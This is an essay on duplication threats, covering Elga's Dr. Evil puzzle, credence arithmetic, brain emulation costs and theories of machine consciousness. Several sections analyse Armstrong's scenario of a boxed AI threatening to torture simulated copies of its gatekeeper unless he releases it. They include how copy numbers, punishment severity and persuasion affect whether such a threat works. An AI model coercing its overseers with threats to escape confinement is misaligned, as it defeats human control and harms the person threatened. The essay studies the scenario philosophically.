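# Could anyone simulate you well enough to make a duplication threat credible?

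## What a duplication threat claims

A duplication threat works by making its target unsure whether they are the original or a copy. The threatener, who may be a person, a group or an AI system, announces that copies of the target exist, either as computer simulations or as physical duplicates. The threatener adds that each copy is hearing the same announcement in what seem to be the same surroundings, and that any copy who refuses a demand will suffer. Because nothing in the target's experience shows whether they are a copy, refusing looks dangerous even to someone who cares nothing for copies and whom the threatener cannot physically reach.

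Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed such threats since the early 2000s, mostly through thought experiments in which they assume that the copies exist and that the target knows it. Whether anyone could make a real threat of this kind depends on philosophy, but also on brain science, the price of computing and what one party can prove to another.

### Dr. Evil and the boxed AI

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to bomb the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter explaining that it has made a duplicate of him and put the duplicate, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's from moment to moment, so both are reading the letter. If Dup goes through the steps of deactivating the station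 and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

Dr. Evil has no sympathy for duplicates, and before the letter came he might have been indifferent to the scheme. But he can no longer rely on his memories of childhood as a young evil mastermind to show that he is Dr. Evil, because Dup has the same memories. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil believes memories can be duplicated but not invented from nothing. He can therefore trust that his memories accurately record Dr. Evil's life, and he doubts only whether he lived it. Elga concludes that he ought to surrender.

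In a short post of February 2010, *The AI in a box boxes you*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, imagined an AI making this threat. The AI is confined, or "boxed", meaning that it is restricted to known hardware and a narrow channel to the outside. Its gatekeeper, Dave, talks to it through a text-only terminal and has just refused to let it out. The AI replies that it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. So far the threat appeals only to Dave's pity. The AI then adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies who decide not to release it. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

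Dave cannot rule out being a copy just because the AI says it will make the copies later, since a copy living through the replay would hear the same words. But if the AI makes copies only after a refusal, their existence depends on the choice the real Dave is making. The blogger Scott Alexander's retelling on Slate Star Codex is easier to analyse because it puts the copying in the past. The AI says that it made a million copies five minutes ago, and that they and the one real person are all hearing the message.

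Elga and Armstrong take different things for granted. Elga's Dr. Evil knows that the Force "never issues false or misleading messages", so Dup's existence, the match between the two men and the torture are all guaranteed. Armstrong's story assumes an AI that can make perfect conscious copies, but doesn't explain how it could learn enough about Dave through a text terminal to do so. The main story doesn't assume that the AI is honest, though a postscript asks readers to also consider the case where Dave knows from its design that it is trustworthy. Alexander also leaves the AI's honesty open, adding "if it's telling the truth" in a parenthesis.

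### Self-locating credence and the number of copies

After reading the letter, Dr. Evil knows that one man is on the moon and another is in a laboratory, and he knows what each is going through, but he lacks a self-locating belief about which of them he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines such beliefs as beliefs about one's position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself, and compares lacking one to having a complete map without the "you are here" arrow. The philosopher David Lewis illustrates the difference with two gods who know every fact about their world. They know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is.

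A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true, and a self-locating credence is a degree of belief about who, where or when one is. Elga works out what Dr. Evil's self-locating credences should be by using centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same. According to Elga's indifference principle, similar centered worlds should get equal credence. So someone who is certain that several people, themselves included, are in the same subjective state should think they are equally likely to be any of them. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, call this principle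 reasonable but reject Elga's proof of it. They too think Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

Suppose the target is certain that there are N copies, all in a state matching the target's, and gives equal credence to being the original and to being each of the copies. These N + 1 credences must sum to 1, so each is 1/(N + 1), and the target's credence in being a copy is N/(N + 1). That is 1/2 for Dr. Evil, who has one duplicate, 9/10 with nine copies, and about 0.999999 with Alexander's million.

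The number of copies, N, also affects how bad the punishment has to be. Let T be the harm the punishment would do to a copy and S the harm surrender would do to the original, measured on the same scale. Assume that the target cares only about themselves and that a copy who complies loses nothing. The expected loss is then T × N/(N + 1) from refusing and S/(N + 1) from complying, so complying is better whenever N × T is greater than S. With a million copies, a punishment slightly more than a millionth as harmful as surrender would be enough.

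The target can use the same arithmetic in defence. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have installed hundreds of brains in vats in his own battlestation, each in a state matching his and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. With 300 such brains and a single Dup, his credence that he is one of his own brains should be 300/302, so he should hold out. The Force could have prepared thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could have prepared millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

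All of this assumes that the copies exist. The indifference principle covers only people within one possible world. Elga dismisses as absurd the stronger claim that every indistinguishable predicament in every possible world deserves equal credence, since anyone who accepted it would have to consider being a brain in a vat as likely as living an ordinary life. So Dave does not reach a credence of 0.999999 that he is a copy just by reading the word "million" on a screen. That credence cannot exceed his credence that copies exist, and how much he should believe the AI's unsupported claim is a separate question.

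### Emulations and behavioural models

A computer might simulate a person or emulate one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results and an emulation as mimicking its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. In their formal version, a system has a state x(t) at time t, a rule f that takes the current state and input to the next state, and a rule g that takes the state to an output. A model with its own rule F simulates the system if, given a near enough starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f once the states are matched one to one.

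The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain.

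People use the word "simulation" for both kinds of model. A clearer name for the diary kind is "behavioural model", because it predicts what a person says or does without reproducing how the brain produces it. A good behavioural model of Dave might help the AI work out which threat would succeed with him, but that would not mean the machine contained someone who was wondering whether he was Dave.

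An emulation need not be accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers would have to measure against the biological original. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a brain emulator from a mind emulation, which is detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind. They reserve "person emulation" for a mind emulation that emulates a particular mind. The boxed AI claims to have person emulations of Dave as he was at a given minute of a given day.

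How much computing this takes depends on the fidelity level, the finest level of detail that a simulation reproduces, such as sentences, neurons or molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this to emulating an old computer, which means reproducing the contents of its memory and the working of its processor but not the electronics underneath. It is an open question where the equivalent stopping point lies in a brain. Computing work is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s, and that the whole mouse brain takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. The hardware has to meet both requirements. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent graphics chip, is fast enough but has at most 0.288 terabytes of memory.

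### What has to hold

Six conditions must all hold for a duplication threat to be true and for its target to have good reason to yield. The table shows how far each condition holds in each of the two stories.

| Link | Dr. Evil | Dave and the boxed AI |
|---|---|---|
| The copy matches the target | Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment | The AI promises perfect copies and an exact replay of five minutes |
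| The copy has experiences | Dup is a physical duplicate of a person | The AI describes the copies as conscious |
| The data to build the copy exist | Dr. Evil is confident that duplication technology exists | Unexplained; the AI reaches Dave through a text terminal |
| The hardware can run it | One duplicate in one replica station | Several million copies inside the box |
| The target has reason to believe all this | Dr. Evil knows that the senders never mislead | Only if Dave knows the AI to be trustworthy |
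| The threatener would carry the threat out | Follows from the senders' truthfulness | Follows if the AI is trustworthy, otherwise open |

How closely the copies match the target and whether they have experiences both affect whether he can be unsure that he is the original. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a game theory paper, assumes that players cannot tell whether they are in a simulation, and considers two objections. The assumption might fail in principle if no computer could simulate consciousness, because an agent that could tell it was conscious would then know it was not simulated. It might also fail in practice, because a capable enough agent could pick an experiment at random and expose the simulation by running it. If either objection held, Dave could tell whether he was a copy, and under the first he could do so even if the copies typed exactly what he types.

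An AI could have enough hardware to simulate Dave but too little data about him, or the reverse. With a warehouse of processors and only a few pages of his typing, it may have no model of Dave to run. An AI that had somehow obtained a complete scan of his brain might still lack the memory to hold it.

The target's reasons for belief are a separate question, because a false threat can still succeed. Dave may open the box if he wrongly believes the copies exist, and he won't open it if he doesn't believe in them, even if they are real. A threatener with limited resources might therefore do better to spend them on convincing Dave than on making copies.

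Finally, the AI would have to carry out the punishment, which in Armstrong's version takes far more simulation than the replay. Replaying five minutes for a million copies comes to about nine and a half years of simulated life, while torturing each copy for a thousand years comes to a billion years. By then Dave has refused, so the AI would gain nothing more from that conversation by torturing the copies, and it would be running them on a machine that he may be about to switch off.

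## How closely a copy must match

Copies can differ from their target in many ways without weakening a duplication threat. Elga's indifference principle applies to two predicaments when they belong to the same possible world and are subjectively indistinguishable, so it doesn't require the "perfect" copies that Armstrong's AI promises.

### What the two conditions require

Under the first condition, a copy must exist at some time in the target's own world, so a copy that somebody could have made but didn't does not count. The copy need not exist at the same time as the target. Elga introduces his principle with the example of O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that at 2:00 he will not remember the first waking. When he wakes, he should consider the two times equally likely. By the same reasoning,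 Dave might now be a copy that the AI runs next week, provided that everything seems to the copy as it seems to Dave today.

To meet the second condition, a copy of Dave must seem to remember Dave's life, see what looks like Dave's office and read the same threat on what looks like Dave's terminal. The wording of the threat also matters. The letter to Dr. Evil opens with an apology for not addressing its reader by name, because the name "Dr. Evil" would have been wrong for Dup.

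The copy may differ from the target in any way the target cannot feel. It doesn't need the same atoms or the same kind of body, though whether a computer could give it experiences at all is a separate question. Elga recalls a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell about a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats. The man notices that a program is feeding the brains the experience of being a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats. Elga agrees that if the man is confident that some of the brains are in states indistinguishable from his own, he should wonder whether he is one of them.

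The copy's actual past and future can also differ from the target's. Dup never had Dr. Evil's childhood, and the scheme depends on the Force being able to torture Dup but not Dr. Evil. The two need to match only from the moment the target hears the threat until the target acts on it. Dave will recall very little of his life in those few minutes, and a copy that lacked his memory of some school trip would feel no different if neither of them thought of the trip. But the threatener cannot know in advance which memories Dave will recall, and Dave may pick an obscure one on purpose.

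Very small differences create a puzzle. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) imagines that Dr. Evil has made 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and put the thousand Dakotas in separate coloured cells. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, in steps too small to see. The Dakota in the green cell should then think she is as likely to be in the next cell as in her own, and so on round the circle, until she gives the red cell as much credence as the green one. That is absurd, because she can see that her walls are green.

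As a repair, Weatherson suggests calling two predicaments similar only if every predicament indistinguishable from one is also indistinguishable from the other. Under this slightly stricter standard, a copy whose office wall differed in shade from Dave's by too little for him to see would technically no longer count as similar. But Dave has no other offices to compare with his own, so he couldn't use the difference to tell which predicament he was in.

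### When only some copies match

A threatener might claim to have N copies of the target, of which only a fraction f match the target's state. There are then Nf matching copies and one original. If the target is certain that the matching copies exist and assigns equal credence to being the original or any one of them, the target's credence in being a copy is Nf/(1 + Nf). The table gives this credence for a million copies. Its last column repeats the earlier comparison of expected losses with Nf in place of N, still assuming that the target is selfish and that a copy who complies loses nothing.

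| Share of copies that match, f | Matching copies, Nf | Credence in being a copy | How bad the punishment must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | About 1 | Over a millionth as harmful as surrender |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.5 | More harmful than surrender |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | About 0.001 | Over 1,000 times as harmful as surrender |

An average of a thousandth of a copy means that the threatener would have to make about a thousand such batches to get one match. The threatener can make up for a low f by running more copies or by threatening something worse. Armstrong's AI threatens a thousand years of torture, so a selfish Dave who believed everything it told him might have reason to give in even in the case shown in the bottom row.

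### How copies drift

A living brain does not always respond to the same input in the same way. Even if the threatener starts a copy in Dave's exact state and feeds it exactly what he sees and hears, random differences in the signals between neurons can build up until the copy has a thought that Dave does not. Many such differences may never lead to a different thought. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, thinks the brain probably has a lot of redundancy to compensate for its noisy parts. A threatener could keep digital copies matched to one another by giving them all the same random numbers, but keeping them matched to Dave would require a record of the noise in his brain.

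Suppose, for illustration, that every 15 seconds half of the copies that still match Dave drift noticeably away from him. After five minutes, or 20 halvings, only about one copy in a million still matches. If there were a million copies to begin with, the formula would then put Dave's credence that he is one of them at about 0.5.

That would be a mistake, because the formula holds only if the original was certain to be in the target's present state. The original's thoughts wander too, and he was no more likely than any copy to end up with these exact thoughts. Let a be the chance that a given copy is in the target's present state and b the chance that the original is. If the target would otherwise think themselves equally likely to be any of the N + 1 people, the odds that they are a copy are N × a to b. When a and b are equal, they cancel, and the odds stay at N to 1. Similarly, if each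 of the million and one people tossed a coin 20 times, few would see the same sequence as Dave, but his sequence would give him no evidence about whether he was a copy.

This extends the reasoning beyond people in the same subjective state, the only cases Elga's principle covers. Bostrom defends such an extension with an analogy. If a known percentage of people carry a stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects, someone who hasn't been tested should take that percentage as their credence in carrying it, even though everyone's experiences are different. He argues that being in a simulation is like carrying the DNA, as long as we know of nothing that would make simulated people's experiences differ from other people's.

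*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) argues that how many people are simulated matters much less once the people are no longer subjectively identical. Someone can then ask whether experiences like theirs are compatible with being simulated, without considering anyone else. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) describes a related tension. If only simulated people with exactly one's own evidence count, there may be few or none. If a looser resemblance is enough, there may be a great many, but then the rest of one's evidence may bear on whether one is simulated. This is less of a problem for a duplication threat than for Bostrom's argument, because the threatener's copies all start from the target's own state and have only minutes to diverge.

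Weatherson argues that the noise might be evidence, because a person who wakes up after being duplicated doesn't know that their fleeting thoughts and sensations were equally likely for the original and the duplicate. So a threatener would have to make the copies' thoughts wander the way Dave's do, though they wouldn't have to reproduce the particular thoughts that pass through his mind. Even if the copies' thoughts wandered differently, Dave could use the difference only if he knew what it was.

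### Checking for flaws

Flaws that only a copy would encounter are more useful to the target. Suppose Dave is nearly certain that he is one of a million copies, and he makes 20 independent checks of his surroundings. The original would find nothing wrong, while a copy would have an even chance of noticing a flaw at each check. Only about one copy in a million would get through all 20 without noticing one, so if Dave finds nothing wrong, his credence that he is a copy would fall to about a half. Ten more checks that found nothing would lower it to about a thousandth.

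But checks that a copy would fail are hard to find. According to Bostrom, a simulated scene needs only enough detail to stop the people in it from noticing irregularities. What they see through an electron microscope must look unsuspicious, but they usually cannot check it against unobserved parts of the microscopic world. If Dave takes down a book he has never read, a copy of him could find invented text on the page and not notice. A book he knows by heart would be a better test. So would a long calculation on his own computer whose answer he can verify. Bostrom names computers as the main case in which a simulation may have to reproduce the hidden workings.

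A threatener who controls the copy's mind could also hide the simulation's flaws from it. Bostrom suggests that the director of a simulation could edit the brain states of anyone who had noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene to avoid it. He is thinking of a civilisation whose enormous computers track everybody's beliefs, whereas the boxed AI would have to track only those of its copies of Dave. If it succeeded every time, all the copies would find nothing wrong and Dave would learn nothing from his 20 checks. The AI could then simulate the office more crudely, but it would need to understand Dave's mind well enough to make a copy feel that he had looked carefully and was satisfied.

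Discussions of dreaming offer a well-known reply to this kind of worry. Dreamers often can't tell that they are dreaming, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't tell that they are awake. Similarly, an edited copy's failure to notice a six-fingered hand doesn't show that the real Dave can't count his fingers. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011). If everyone who believes he is Napoleon bets on it, all but one will go broke. But an externalist, who thinks that what a person is justified in believing can depend on facts outside their mind, may give the real Napoleon different advice from the others.

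The dreaming reply works best against copies whose judgement the threatener has damaged. An accurate copy in an accurately simulated office reasons as well as Dave does. It counts its fingers correctly and is wrong only about where it is, so the real Dave cannot claim to be thinking more clearly. Editing the copy therefore has a drawback for the threatener, because it lets the target reply that a sound mind can tell the difference. Against an accurate copy, the target would need to show that the original has better evidence even when both are thinking equally well.

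### Whether the original has better evidence

The obvious evidence that Dr. Evil is not Dup would be his memory of being Dr. Evil, but Elga argues that knowing about Dup undermines this evidence. People normally ought to trust their memories, but other beliefs can undermine that trust. For example, you would normally rely on your memory that nobody has tickled you in the last five minutes. But if you were sure that tickling made so little impression on you that you would have forgotten it already, you could conclude nothing from not remembering any.

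Weatherson points out that Elga relies on an internalist view of experience and evidence, on which two people who feel the same in every way have the same experiences and evidence. Some philosophers reject this view. John Campbell holds that two people in duplicate prison cells, looking at duplicate coffee cups, have different experiences because each is experiencing a different cup. If Campbell is right, Dr. Evil and Dup are never in similar predicaments, and Elga's principle may be true but almost never applies. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence depends on what they know. If Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, his evidence rules out his being Dup, who does not have that knowledge.

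If either view is right, better copying won't help the threatener, because the original's advantage lies in his actual connection to the world. Weatherson concedes that it would beg the question to cite these views against Elga without arguing for them. He concludes only that someone who is unsure whether evidence works this way should also be unsure whether they learn anything from waking up after a duplication.

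Thomas considers the same difficulty for the argument that we are probably simulated. We seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, and most simulated worlds would not really be like that, so this knowledge would be evidence that we are not simulated. One response is to accept internalism and count only how the universe appears as evidence. In another response, Bostrom argued in 2005 that when almost everyone's perceptions are misleading about some fact, nobody who knows this can simply trust appearances. Thomas adds that a person may have such evidence and still be poorly placed to tell that they have it, and it could then be reasonable not to rely on it.

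The last two responses also apply to Dave. If he has good reason to think that a million people are having his exact experience and only one of them is in a real office, he can hardly know that his office is real from how it looks. This response is weaker if only one copy in a billion matches, since hardly anyone in his apparent position would then be deceived. So even a target who rejects Elga's view of evidence may be vulnerable to many good copies, but has little to fear from the same number of bad ones.

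### Whether equal credence is compulsory

Even if the copies match and the original has no better evidence than they do, it takes a further argument to show that the target should divide credence equally between being the original and being each copy. Elga imagines that researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while a man called Al is asleep, and duplicate him whatever the result. He argues that when Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, or if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. These three claims can all be true only if Al is equally confident of being Al and of being the duplicate.

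Elga defends the last of them by imagining that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. He argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake in that subjective state either way. Even if Al dreaded the coma the night before, he is not entitled to conclude when he wakes that he has escaped it.

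Azhar, Guth and Namjoo object that this is circular, because waking up is uninformative about the coin only if Al already gives equal credence to being each man. A short calculation supports their objection. Let p be Al's credence that he is Al if he knew only that both men existed. When one of them wakes, his credence in heads should be 0.1p/(0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)), which is 0.1 if p is 1/2 and 0.5 if p is 0.9. Elga can reply that a p of 0.9 seems hard to justify when both men would have the same memories and the same experience of waking. That is a good reason for equal credence, but it supports the principle directly and makes the coin unnecessary.

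Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue for the principle in another way in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. They start from the idea that changing only an observer's environment should not affect the probabilities the observer gives to outcomes in a local system. They derive equal credence for each copy in non-quantum cases from a strengthened version of this idea. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo reject only Elga's proof, so their objection does not change how good the copies must be. It does mean that a target who refuses to split credence equally is not contradicting a proof.

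Weatherson's main objection relies on a distinction between risk, where there are good reasons for a particular probability, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where there are none. He thinks that Al is uncertain in this sense about who he is, and that his credence should be a range of values, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1. Al can treat both possibilities alike by giving each the same range. Elga assumes that Al's credence in heads stays at 10% because Al has no reason to raise or lower it, but Weatherson argues that it could become a range as well.

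Weatherson gives the example of Jane, who knows that her friend Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. At first she gives each number a probability of one in six. She knows nothing about the horses, so when she hears that Mack has won, she becomes as uncertain about the number he rolled as about which horse won. If Weatherson is right, even a million flawless copies need not make a target nearly certain of being a copy. A target whose probability of being a copy ranged from 0 to 1 would have no single expected loss to weigh against the loss from surrendering.

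Elga's principle also conflicts with other plausible assumptions. In a thought experiment from *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), a woman called Freya is multiplied into M copies if a fair coin lands heads. The paper combines Elga's principle with the assumption that someone's predictions should not change when they learn which of several identical copies they are, if all the copies face the same procedure. Together, these imply that Freya's credence in seeing tails should be 1/(M + 1). Her friend Wigner, who has the same information but will not be copied, should have a credence of 1/2. Anyone who thinks that two people with the same information and the same theory should agree about a single coin must reject one of the other assumptions, possibly Elga's principle.

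Adlam goes further, arguing that no way of dividing credence among subjectively identical people is rationally compulsory. The chance of heads depends on how the coin behaves, but no process assigns a person to be Dr. Evil or Dup, so there is nothing for the credences to match. In Adlam's view, the credences only express how much someone cares about each of the people they might be. She imagines five sleeping copies who are assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and fed in proportion to them for a year. On waking, each bets on their own number. If they want to maximize the group's winnings and count everyone equally, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10.

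On this view Dave may bet that he is the original, however good the copies are. David Builes, whose argument Adlam discusses, finds this confidence strange, since Dave would know that every copy was equally confident of being the original. Adlam answers that such a disagreement shows a mistake only if just one credence was correct to begin with. But if Dave turns out to be a copy, having chosen not to care about copies will not spare him the punishment.

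## Whether a simulated person has experiences

If computer simulations feel nothing, Dave can conclude from his own experiences that he isn't one, however many the AI runs. People usually ask whether simulations can feel to work out how to treat them. The target of a duplication threat also has a selfish reason to ask, because they could be a simulated copy only if simulations can feel.

A mailing-list message by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Re: New website: The Simulation Argument* (2001), quotes an early exchange between Bostrom and a reader called Emlyn. Emlyn told Bostrom that his principle of indifference could apply only if simulated beings did not differ significantly from actual ones. Bostrom agreed, and said he called this assumption substrate independence and did not argue for it. A later forum post, *Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states*, rejects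 the assumption and concludes that you are unlikely to be inside a computer simulation.

### How doubt about experience weakens a threat

Let c be the target's credence that simulations as detailed as the threatener's have experiences. Suppose the target is certain that the threatener is running N simulations, that all of them match the target's state if they have experiences, and that each run counts as a separate person, which is disputed when the runs are identical. If the simulations have experiences, the target's credence in being a copy should be N/(N + 1). If they don't, it should be zero. Weighting the two cases by c and 1 − c gives c × N/(N + 1), which is never more than c.

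This removes most of the advantage of running many copies. For a selfish target, let T again be the harm of the punishment and S the harm of surrender. The expected loss is T × cN/(N + 1) from refusing and S × (1 − cN/(N + 1)) from complying. When N is large and c is not very close to 1, complying is better only if T is more than (1 − c)/c times S. If c is 0.9, the punishment must be more than a ninth as harmful as surrender, so one that is a millionth as harmful is no longer enough, even with a million copies. If c is 0.1, it must be more than nine times as harmful. Going from a thousand copies to a million barely changes these figures. If the target doubts that simulated people have experiences, the threatener would do better to threaten something worse, or to run fewer simulations in more detail if the detail raised c.

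The calculation assumes that the number of simulations is not evidence about whether simulations have experiences. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) adapts a puzzle from Bostrom that tests this assumption. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while you lie anaesthetised in a windowless room. On heads she wakes a thousand copies of you in identical rooms, and on tails she wakes only you. On waking, some people would put the odds of heads at 1000 to 1, because heads puts a thousand times as many people in their position. By the same reasoning, the odds that Dave is a copy would be cN to 1, or 10,000 to 1 with a million simulations and a c of 0.01.

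If so, the AI could make almost anyone nearly certain that simulations have experiences, just by running more of them. That is hard to accept, because the number of programs on a machine seems to have no bearing on what experience is. But keeping the odds at 50/50 has a strange consequence too. In Aaronson's second version, if the coin lands heads, a thousand people wake, 999 of them in blue rooms and one in a white room. Someone who stayed at 50/50 in the first version and now wakes to white walls should therefore be almost certain of tails. Treating c as a ceiling at least respects Elga's rule that indifference applies only within a single possible world.

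### Substrate independence and gradual replacement

Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind can exist in many different materials, provided they carry out the right computations. Bostrom needs only a modest version of it, which is that a program would be conscious if it reproduced the brain's computational processes in fine detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. Chemicals smaller than a synapse can still matter, as long as they affect experience only through those processes. He doesn't assume that behaving like a human in every situation would be enough to make a program conscious. So someone who accepts Bostrom's assumption can give a high c to a detailed emulation of Dave and a very low one to a behavioural model that types the same messages.

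The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for extending the thesis to silicon. The neuroscientist Anil Seth summarises it, along with several replies, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Replacing one cell seems unlikely to affect their consciousness, so it is hard to see why replacing a hundred, or all of them, would. If consciousness did fade, the person would go on talking about their experiences exactly as before while having fewer and fewer of them. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson asks whether there is "some magical moment" at which consciousness would disappear.

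Ned Block replies that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, then replacing the cells does change the person's experience, though the person might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon parts could do what the cells do. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that diffuses freely through cell membranes. Silicon cells would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Other research suggests that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their metabolism, which a replacement part would not produce.

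The AI making the threat could answer Cao's objection by simulating the nitric oxide too, though this more detailed simulation would take more computing power. Adding detail would not answer Block's objection, because experience might depend on the material the brain is made of.

### Integrated information theory

In the replacement argument, silicon parts take over the physical positions of neurons. The boxed AI would instead run a program on ordinary processors, which fetch numbers from memory and change a few at a time. This difference matters a great deal under the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory.

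Tononi's theory ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Φ measures how far the whole of a system influences its parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. The theory also has a rule for what counts as a single system, so nobody can treat a computer as one just for convenience. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to a computer and finds that it would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch accept that even a flawless simulation of a human brain would therefore not be conscious.

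According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), Findlay and colleagues made the argument more precise in 2024. They argued that a stored-program computer can reproduce everything another logical system does and still, under the theory, not have the same experiences. But the theory doesn't require biology. It implies that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the way people are.

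A gatekeeper who was certain of integrated information theory could therefore ignore copies on conventional processors, however detailed they were. The theory gives a less certain gatekeeper much less protection. Suppose Dave is 70% confident in the theory and sure that emulations feel if it is false. His c is then 0.3, and a punishment two and a half times as harmful as surrender would be enough to make a selfish Dave comply, which is far less than Armstrong's AI threatens.

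### Biological views

The philosopher John Searle argued against minds in software with his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. He concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. His view, biological naturalism, is that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's neurobiology. Seth uses the same name for a slightly different claim, that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

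Seth argues that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that it can move between machines, but brains evolved without pressure for such a separation. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, and Seth suggests that the predictions underlying conscious perception grew out of the body's need to regulate itself and stay alive. He thinks consciousness is unlikely in AI as it is now developing and more plausible in systems that are more like brains or living things, but he doesn't claim to have proved that machines cannot be conscious. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that Seth's "The Mythology of Conscious AI", which makes a similar case, won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique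 to living systems.

Seth also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. A defender of simulated minds might answer that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that computation is enough for experience. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* offers a better counterexample: a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation can amount to performing it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether experience is a computation, like addition, or something a simulation can only represent, like rain.

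Kanai and Ma try to specify what a simulation would have to preserve. In earlier work they treated two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of inputs. By that standard, a brain is equivalent to an enormous lookup table that lists a response to everything that could happen to it. They now consider the standard incomplete, and would also compare what happens when someone interferes with the internal parts. The system must respond correctly across a range of inputs and disturbances, so playing back a recording of Dave's brain activity would not be enough. If consciousness depends on this causal organisation, anything that has it is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma do not claim that present digital systems have this organisation. They argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must say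 which part of the structure is missing. Tononi and Seth each suggest what that part might be.

The table compares what the three main views imply for different kinds of copy.

| Would it have experiences? | Substrate independence, as Bostrom assumes it | Integrated information theory | Seth's biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model on an ordinary computer | Not assumed | No | Unlikely |
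| Detailed emulation on an ordinary computer | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Silicon hardware with a brain's causal structure | Yes | Yes | More plausible, but open |
| Physical duplicate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These views help only a target whose supposed copies are software, so they don't help Dr. Evil, whose duplicate, Dup, is physical.

### Predictors and nonperson predicates

Even a very crude behavioural model can predict some choices. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked its user to press the G and H keys in any order. It guessed each press from patterns in the earlier ones and was right about 70% of the time, although it plainly did not contain a copy of the user.

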